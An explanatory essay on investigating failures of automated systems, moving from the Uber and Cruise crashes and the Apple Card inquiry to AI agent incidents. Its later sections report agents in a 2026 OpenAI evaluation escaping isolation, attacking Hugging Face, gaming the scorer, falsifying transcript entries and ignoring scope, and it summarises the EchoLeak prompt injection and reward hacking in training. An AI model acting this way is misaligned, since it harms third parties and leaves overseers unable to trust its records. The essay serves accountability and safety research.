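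With both rules removed, the speed at impact would have been about 30 mph instead of 39, by a rough calculation. Uber had also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. If the car could have braked at the system's maximum force immediately, the speed would have fallen to about 18 mph. These figures ignore any delay in the brakes. As with the loan applicant's low income and missed payment, the combined effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects.

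Replay also becomes less certain once the new software acts differently from the old. If the car had braked earlier, its cameras and lidar would have recorded the street from different positions, and the pedestrian might have reacted to the car. From then on, engineers have to simulate what the sensors would have detected and what people would have done. Replay is therefore most reliable for questions such as when the new software would have recognised the pedestrian, and less reliable for events several seconds later.

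### The Apple Card inquiry

A person who disputes a credit decision usually has much less evidence than a crash investigator. In November 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained publicly that his credit limit on Apple's new card was twenty times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Other couples reported similar differences. Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, set the limits.

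The New York State Department of Financial Services had to determine whether the bank discriminated against women in general and why it had given particular people the credit limits they complained about. For the first question, it analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York. In its March 2021 report, the Department found no evidence of unlawful discrimination and concluded that men and women with similar credit characteristics generally had similar outcomes.

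With so many applicants, a statistical test can detect very small average differences. If half were women and the bank approved about half of the women and half of the men, the margin of error for the difference in approval rates would be about 0.3 percentage points. But the test could still miss errors that affect a small group. If the bank had wrongly refused 500 recently divorced women among 200,000 female applicants, the approval rate for women would fall by only 0.25 points, less than the margin of error.

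The result also depends on what counts as a similar applicant. If a couple's loans and cards have always been in the husband's name, his credit history will look stronger than his wife's, even if they have paid every bill together. Comparing applicants with similar histories would show that the bank treated her like a man with the same short history. That is relevant to whether the bank broke the law, but it doesn't settle whether credit histories fairly measure how reliably married women repay.

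The Department looked at the applications of people who had complained. The bank gave reasons for these decisions, including credit scores, debts, income and missed payments. These reasons helped explain how spouses who shared their finances could receive different limits, which the statistical analysis could not do. Rerunning Heinemeier Hansson's application with the sex changed to female would not have helped, because the bank said its model did not use sex.

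The Department also criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency. Applicants given clear reasons at the start might still have objected to them, but would have had less cause to suspect that the model was using their sex.

### What feature attribution could have added

McDermid and colleagues propose feature attribution as one of the methods for accident investigators. Neither the NTSB's account of the Tempe crash nor the published findings on the Apple Card rely on it, and Exponent's description of its methods does not mention it. Investigators mostly used logs, playback, design documents and interviews. In the Apple Card case, the Department used statistical tests and the bank's reasons for individual decisions.

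Attribution would have been little help in explaining the most important steps in the two crashes, because engineers had written those steps as explicit rules that an investigator can read. Uber's engineers had decided that the system should discard an object's history and wait a second before braking, and Cruise's had decided how the taxi should respond to a side impact.

Attribution also can't easily reveal a calculation that the system never made. Exponent found that the Cruise taxi had checked whether the pedestrian or the other car would cross its path, but its planning did not account for the two hitting each other. A list of the most important inputs to the taxi's plan would not have revealed that omission, which Exponent found by comparing the predicted paths with how the planning system used them.

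Feature attribution would have been more useful for the parts of the system that learned from data. Nobody explained why Uber's system kept switching between "vehicle" and "other". An attribution might have shown, for example, that the bicycle frame made the system more likely to choose "vehicle". Uber's engineers could have used this to improve their training data. The NTSB had less need for it, because it considered classification errors inevitable in an experimental system and wanted Uber to have other safeguards for when they occurred.

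Investigators may have more reason to use attribution or examine activations as carmakers replace separate systems for detection, prediction and planning with one large neural network that turns camera images into steering and braking. Such a network may not produce a sequence of classifications like the one from Tempe unless its developers train it to, and investigators would have fewer written rules to read. They could still use replay if the company had kept the sensor data and the exact version of the network.

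## Investigating incidents with language models and agents

Investigators will rarely find a written rule like Uber's one-second pause in a language model, but they may have an agent's chain of thought. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a way to sort the possible causes of an agent's failure and lists the records investigators need to test each one.

### Three kinds of cause

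Ezell and colleagues borrow from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, which treats an accident as the end of a chain of causes. Their chain has three parts:

- **System factors** are the features of an agent that stay the same wherever people use it. They include its training data and methods, its system prompt (standing instructions that the developer adds to every conversation) and its scaffolding, the ordinary code that connects the model to its tools.
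- **Contextual factors** belong to a particular use, such as an ambiguous request, a broken tool or a web page with false information.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible failures in how the agent handles the task. It may miss something, misunderstand it, choose a bad course of action or carry out a good one badly.

A coding assistant asked to add subscription payments to a website might overlook existing code, fail to recognise that subscribers pay every month, build its own form for card numbers instead of using the payment company's safer one, or leave out error handling. Ezell and colleagues call these errors cognitive without assuming that agents think as people do. A cognitive error is the last link in the chain of causes leading to an incident, so investigators who identify one still need to find out what made it likely.

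Each kind of cause requires different records:

| Record | What it helps identify |
|---|---|
| System documentation and a log of changes | System factors |
| The user's request and the material the agent read | Contextual factors |
| The tools' versions, permissions and errors | Contextual factors |
| Chain of thought, answers and actions | All three |
| Exact model version and settings, with access to run it | All three, mainly by reconstructing the incident |

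EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, meant that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential information. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from what Microsoft and the researchers published whether the model mistook the hidden instructions for the user's own or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. The first would be an error of understanding and the second an error of decision, and they might need different fixes. The model's chain of thought might help to distinguish them, though it does not always reflect how the model reached its output.

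Companies often delete such records quickly. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to store nothing. They recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period, and for longer when an agent does riskier work, such as handling somebody's money. Keeping logs longer takes more storage and reduces privacy, but a customer who notices a wrong payment after six weeks may otherwise find that the records needed to explain it have been deleted.

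### Two chatbot failures in 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model began to flatter users and agree with them too readily, a fault researchers call sycophancy. Ezell and colleagues recount that OpenAI suspected several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but together they may have made the model sycophantic.

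This is a system factor, and investigators could not have found it in the log of any single conversation. They needed to know what OpenAI had changed and how the model behaved across many conversations. Even then, OpenAI had only an unproven hypothesis. If we count three changes, testing all eight combinations would require six more versions of the model, because the old model has none of the changes and the faulty model has all three. Testing each change separately could miss a combined effect, as with Uber's two braking rules.

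A month later, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said someone had modified the system prompt to direct Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. This explanation is much easier to test, because engineers can restore the old prompt and ask the same questions again.

The test would not explain why anybody could make that change without being stopped. The aviation scheme that Ezell and colleagues take as a model has separate levels for organisational influences and unsafe supervision, but none of their own three categories is specific to either. An investigator who followed the categories strictly might record "system prompt" as the cause and stop there. In the Tempe investigation, the NTSB learned a great deal by asking how Uber supervised its testing.

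### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. During the test, agents that were supposed to work in isolation began exchanging messages, got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents used an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, although no person had told them to attack anything outside the test.

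OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to its premises to examine the evidence. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work over three visits. The researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and chain of thought. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

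Many of the transcripts contained millions of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Even if the average was only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than seven years to read them all. The researchers therefore had AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, which used about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI supplied.

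The researchers ran twelve searches over the full set of transcripts, each for a different kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. The model listed relevant entries, explained their context and rated their importance from 1 to 5. An analysis agent then read the highest-rated entries and some random ones and wrote a summary. The researchers also read selected passages themselves and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

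The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so to put events in order, the investigators had to estimate when each action happened. They started from moments when an agent had looked up the time, estimated the times in between, and checked the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. They could then trace messages on the board to the agents that wrote and read them.

They also used the messages to check whether they had the right transcripts. By the second visit, OpenAI had given them about 285 transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random, found that 15 concerned the attack, and could identify the writer of only three. OpenAI later identified the writers of six, and its own larger check suggested that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI used a simple text search to select almost 1,200 transcripts, including some the researchers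 already had. The researchers then checked another 100 random messages and found the exact action that produced 93 of them and a likely author for six more. With one failure in 100, the true coverage could be as low as about 95%, but that would still be a large improvement.

Other investigators could copy this check, which uses one record to measure the gaps in another. The extra transcripts also changed the findings. The researchers didn't discover until the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own records. A report written after the two days OpenAI first planned would not have included this.

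### Inferring why the agents attacked

A chronology of what the agents did doesn't explain why they did it. An agent's motive can mean simply the purpose stated in its written reasoning. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it, and less to steal answers.

They had analysis agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label every purpose they found:

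| Purpose in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts at the tasks | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These labels hardly separate the two main explanations, because at least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the first two labels. The conclusion depends more on a second classification, in which an analysis agent chose one main purpose for each agent. The analysis agent chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other attempts for about 30%. The researchers warn that these purposes were often hard to distinguish and that they did not have time to check the labels carefully.

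The agents' behaviour supports the conclusion too. Many had tasks that nobody could complete as intended, and they had already worked out how to produce the expected answers. But their reasoning indicated that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. Stolen answers would not have got them past such a check, but information about the scorer might have. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

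The agents' purpose affects which fix would work. If they were mainly looking for solutions, OpenAI could make similar incidents less likely by using tasks whose solutions are not stored anywhere. If they were trying to fool the scorer, new tasks would not help much unless OpenAI also removed the impossible ones.

In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the impossible tasks were a contextual factor, and so was the paper about the test, which had led the agents to expect a stricter scorer. The agents' main cognitive error was probably in their decision-making. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent noted in its reasoning that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search found between three and six agents that considered alerting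 a person, but none of them did so.

A desire for a high score doesn't easily explain why some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing but would produce information for others. They may have acted out of loyalty to the group, but some had already seen an answer obtained by cheating and expected to fail anyway, so they had little to lose. One wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An OpenAI researcher offered another possible explanation, that training had taught the models to collaborate with other agents. Investigators can't determine which explanation is right from the transcripts, because an agent's reasoning does not include the history of its training.

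### Gaps, false entries and unreliable readers

At least 96 transcripts, roughly 7% of the set, contained false entries. Agents falsified the record of what a tool had returned or which command they had run. In one transcript, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST".

All the false entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious experiments, and the agents' reasoning indicated that the entries were meant to deceive the scorer, not people. But the searches missed some known cases, so the true number is probably higher. Skilful falsifications would be the hardest to find, so investigators can't assume that the entries they missed resemble the ones they found.

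One remedy is to compare the transcripts with records that the agents could not alter. In Tempe, the streaming companies' records exposed the operator's false account. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its forensic analysis, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. If an agent had hidden an action against Hugging Face from its transcript, the action might still appear in that analysis, but the analysis would not help with actions inside OpenAI's systems.

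Most of the transcripts were also missing a little activity, partly because some of the agents' environments had reset and erased recent history. The researchers estimated that they had slightly over 90% of the activity on the board. Agents also communicated elsewhere, though probably much less. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained enough control of its systems that they might have been able to edit old messages. The researchers thought such edits unlikely, because they had seen no earlier attempt succeed and the agents had little reason to make them.

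The reliability of the analysis agents may be a larger problem. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. For example, one did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively when it used stolen login details to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. A second analysis agent suggested that the first might have *overstated* the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

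GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so the researchers were using the model to investigate copies of itself. They found no sign that it had lied to them, but thought they might have missed it if it had. Investigators could use another company's model, which might make different mistakes. They could also insert a few known cases of deception into the transcripts and count how many the analysis agents report, much as researchers plant faults to test explanation methods. This would give readers an error rate for the kinds of deception that were planted.

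These weaknesses don't affect every conclusion equally. Thousands of messages, two sets of company records and Hugging Face's analysis support the claim that a large group of agents attacked the company. The finding that agents very rarely tried to deceive people depends much more on the analysis agents, because deception would also look rare if they had missed it.

### OpenAI's search for causes in training

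Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to investigate how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI examined this in its own technical report, published on the same day in August. The company searched the reasoning, actions and outputs from millions of past attempts at tasks and found earlier signs of each main element of the incident:

- Cheating had become more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a hidden program found a way to copy it, and the training procedure rewarded the copy.
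- During one run, agents increasingly explored parts of their environment that were out of bounds. This happened especially when they lacked a tool they needed or it did not work.
- Agents improvised ways to communicate. Over one run this remained about equally common, but serious cases, such as sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply.

OpenAI thinks the improvised communication developed from legitimate training with a tool that lets agents work together. It also found that agents had used a shared message board during training in May, two months before the attack, and that the research model had trained while such a board existed.

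This is plausible evidence for a cause in training, but it isn't proof, because a trend over a training run may have other explanations. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going out of bounds at each step. It will do so in about 10% of 100-step tasks and about 33% of 400-step tasks. If agents had only learned to work longer before giving up, the share of tasks in which they went out of bounds could have more than tripled, even if the chance at each step stayed the same. OpenAI might still want to prevent this, but the remedy would differ from the one for rewarded cheating.

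The direct test would be to retrain the model without the episodes in which it was rewarded for cheating and repeat the evaluation, but this could be extremely expensive. A cheaper test would compare saved versions of the model from before and after those episodes, although the later version would also have learned many other things.

The evidence about the immediate situation is stronger. Of the evaluation's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed there. Agents with a larger reasoning allowance were also more likely to use the board. The two factors may work together, because an agent that can't solve its task has more opportunity to look for other ways to pass if it can reason for longer.

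OpenAI also tested how changing the model's situation affected its behavior. After the incident, it built a test that measures how often a model breaks into infrastructure during the same kind of task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the system prompt and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. This is good evidence that those conditions matter, but it doesn't show whether the prompt or the software made the difference, or what gave the model the tendency to break in.

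The two reports disagree in places. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues put more weight on information about the scorer. Most of the sampled agents mentioned both, so this disagreement may be a difference of emphasis.

The disagreement about false entries is harder to resolve. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed to manipulate the record of tool use affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if those transcripts came from different logs than the ones the graders and monitors use, but neither report confirms this. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their agreement did not cover checking its claims. Someone with access to both sets of logs could settle the matter by comparing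 the entries for a few of the 96 cases.

Neither report fully explains why OpenAI did not stop the agents sooner. On 27 June, a security tool alerted the company to unusual activity, which staff traced to agents using an internal service as a message board. The person on call advised that the evaluation did not have to stop. The service failed on 4 July, OpenAI repaired it, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response and is still reviewing how it handles such incidents.

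OpenAI says that its new system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but the company revised the system after learning what had happened. A fairer test would use behaviour that the system's designers had not seen.

### Access for independent investigators

On 28 July, METR proposed that AI companies keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. According to The Decoder's summary, an investigation should establish what happened and what purposes drove it, trace those purposes to their origin in training, and judge whether the company's planned remedies would work. METR did not regard the Hugging Face attack as an isolated case. In May it had published a report on 44 incidents in which agents from several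 large developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

The investigation in August provided only part of the access METR wanted:

| Access METR wants | What the researchers had |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model |
| Complete transcripts | Nearly complete for users of the main board from 7 to 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Nine OpenAI researchers |
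| Searches of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |
| Retraining with parts of the data removed | Outside the agreed scope |

Without the research model, the researchers could not test their explanations by changing one factor and running an agent again. For example, they could not check whether the same model would have joined the attack if its task had been possible. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, and a secure experiment may still be possible because OpenAI kept a copy.

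The company also kept the stored data from the service that agents used as a board before July. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from that period, so a later investigation could learn much more about how the behaviour began.

The agreement set seven questions and covered 26 June to 13 July. It excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the company's safeguards and response, and whether the models would have done something worse in other circumstances. One critic welcomed the investigation but complained that the team was much too small and the scope much too narrow. The critic also asked why outsiders were not investigating the other break-ins as well.

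Starting with a narrow investigation has some merit. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and accepts that a smaller one can give the public basic facts sooner. This one appeared about six weeks after the attack ended. But it excluded the questions that would show whether OpenAI has fixed the problem, and those should still be answered later.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, compared with more than a hundred in the researchers' private report, and removed some details of how the research model was trained. According to the published report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. That helps, but readers still can't judge whether the thirty quotations are typical.

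Wijk and colleagues took no payment beyond the computing credits, but they knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They write that this influenced some of their judgements about drafting and editing, although they stand by their conclusions. The NTSB did not need Uber's invitation to investigate, but when access depends on a company's goodwill, even careful investigators have a reason to be tactful.

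On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony to the US Senate about the incident and similar patterns across the industry. A week later, METR argued that companies should protect the tools they use to observe AI systems as carefully as critical security infrastructure, because AI systems have begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI's proposal to store transcripts where nobody can alter them would serve the same purpose only if agents can't falsify an entry before it is stored.

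OpenAI's November agreements with METR and three other assessors could provide the training data and saved versions of models that a root-cause investigation needs. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal system for detecting misaligned behaviour and found several new vulnerabilities.
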